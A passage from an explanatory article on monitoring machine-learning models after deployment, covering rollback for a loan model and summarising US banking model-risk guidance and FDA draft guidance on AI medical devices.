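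RAR's canary would be impractical here because RAR waits for labels once before retraining and once in each stage of the canary. At 1,000 loans a month, the whole process would take about 40 months. A better plan is to keep the old model available after the switch, compare early missed payments with what the new model's predictions imply, and roll back if they are worse.

### What regulators ask firms to monitor

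US banking regulators recommend a similar range of responses. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued by the Federal Reserve and two other agencies in April 2026, describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and ongoing monitoring for changes in products, clients, data relevance and market conditions. When a model no longer performs as expected, a bank may need an overlay (a correction on top of the model's output, like the lender's provisional one), recalibration or redevelopment. The guidance sets no numerical thresholds and lets each bank decide how often to monitor. It isn't binding, is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI.

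In draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, the US regulator, the FDA, asks manufacturers to report performance with confidence intervals and to include results for important subgroups of patients. If users need to monitor a device to keep it safe and effective, the manufacturer should describe the tools for doing so. According to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance*, the draft also covers how manufacturers should describe their own monitoring after a device goes on sale. Under separate final guidance, summarised by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), manufacturers can specify certain model updates in advance. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those updates exactly as planned, which can bring improvements to market much sooner.
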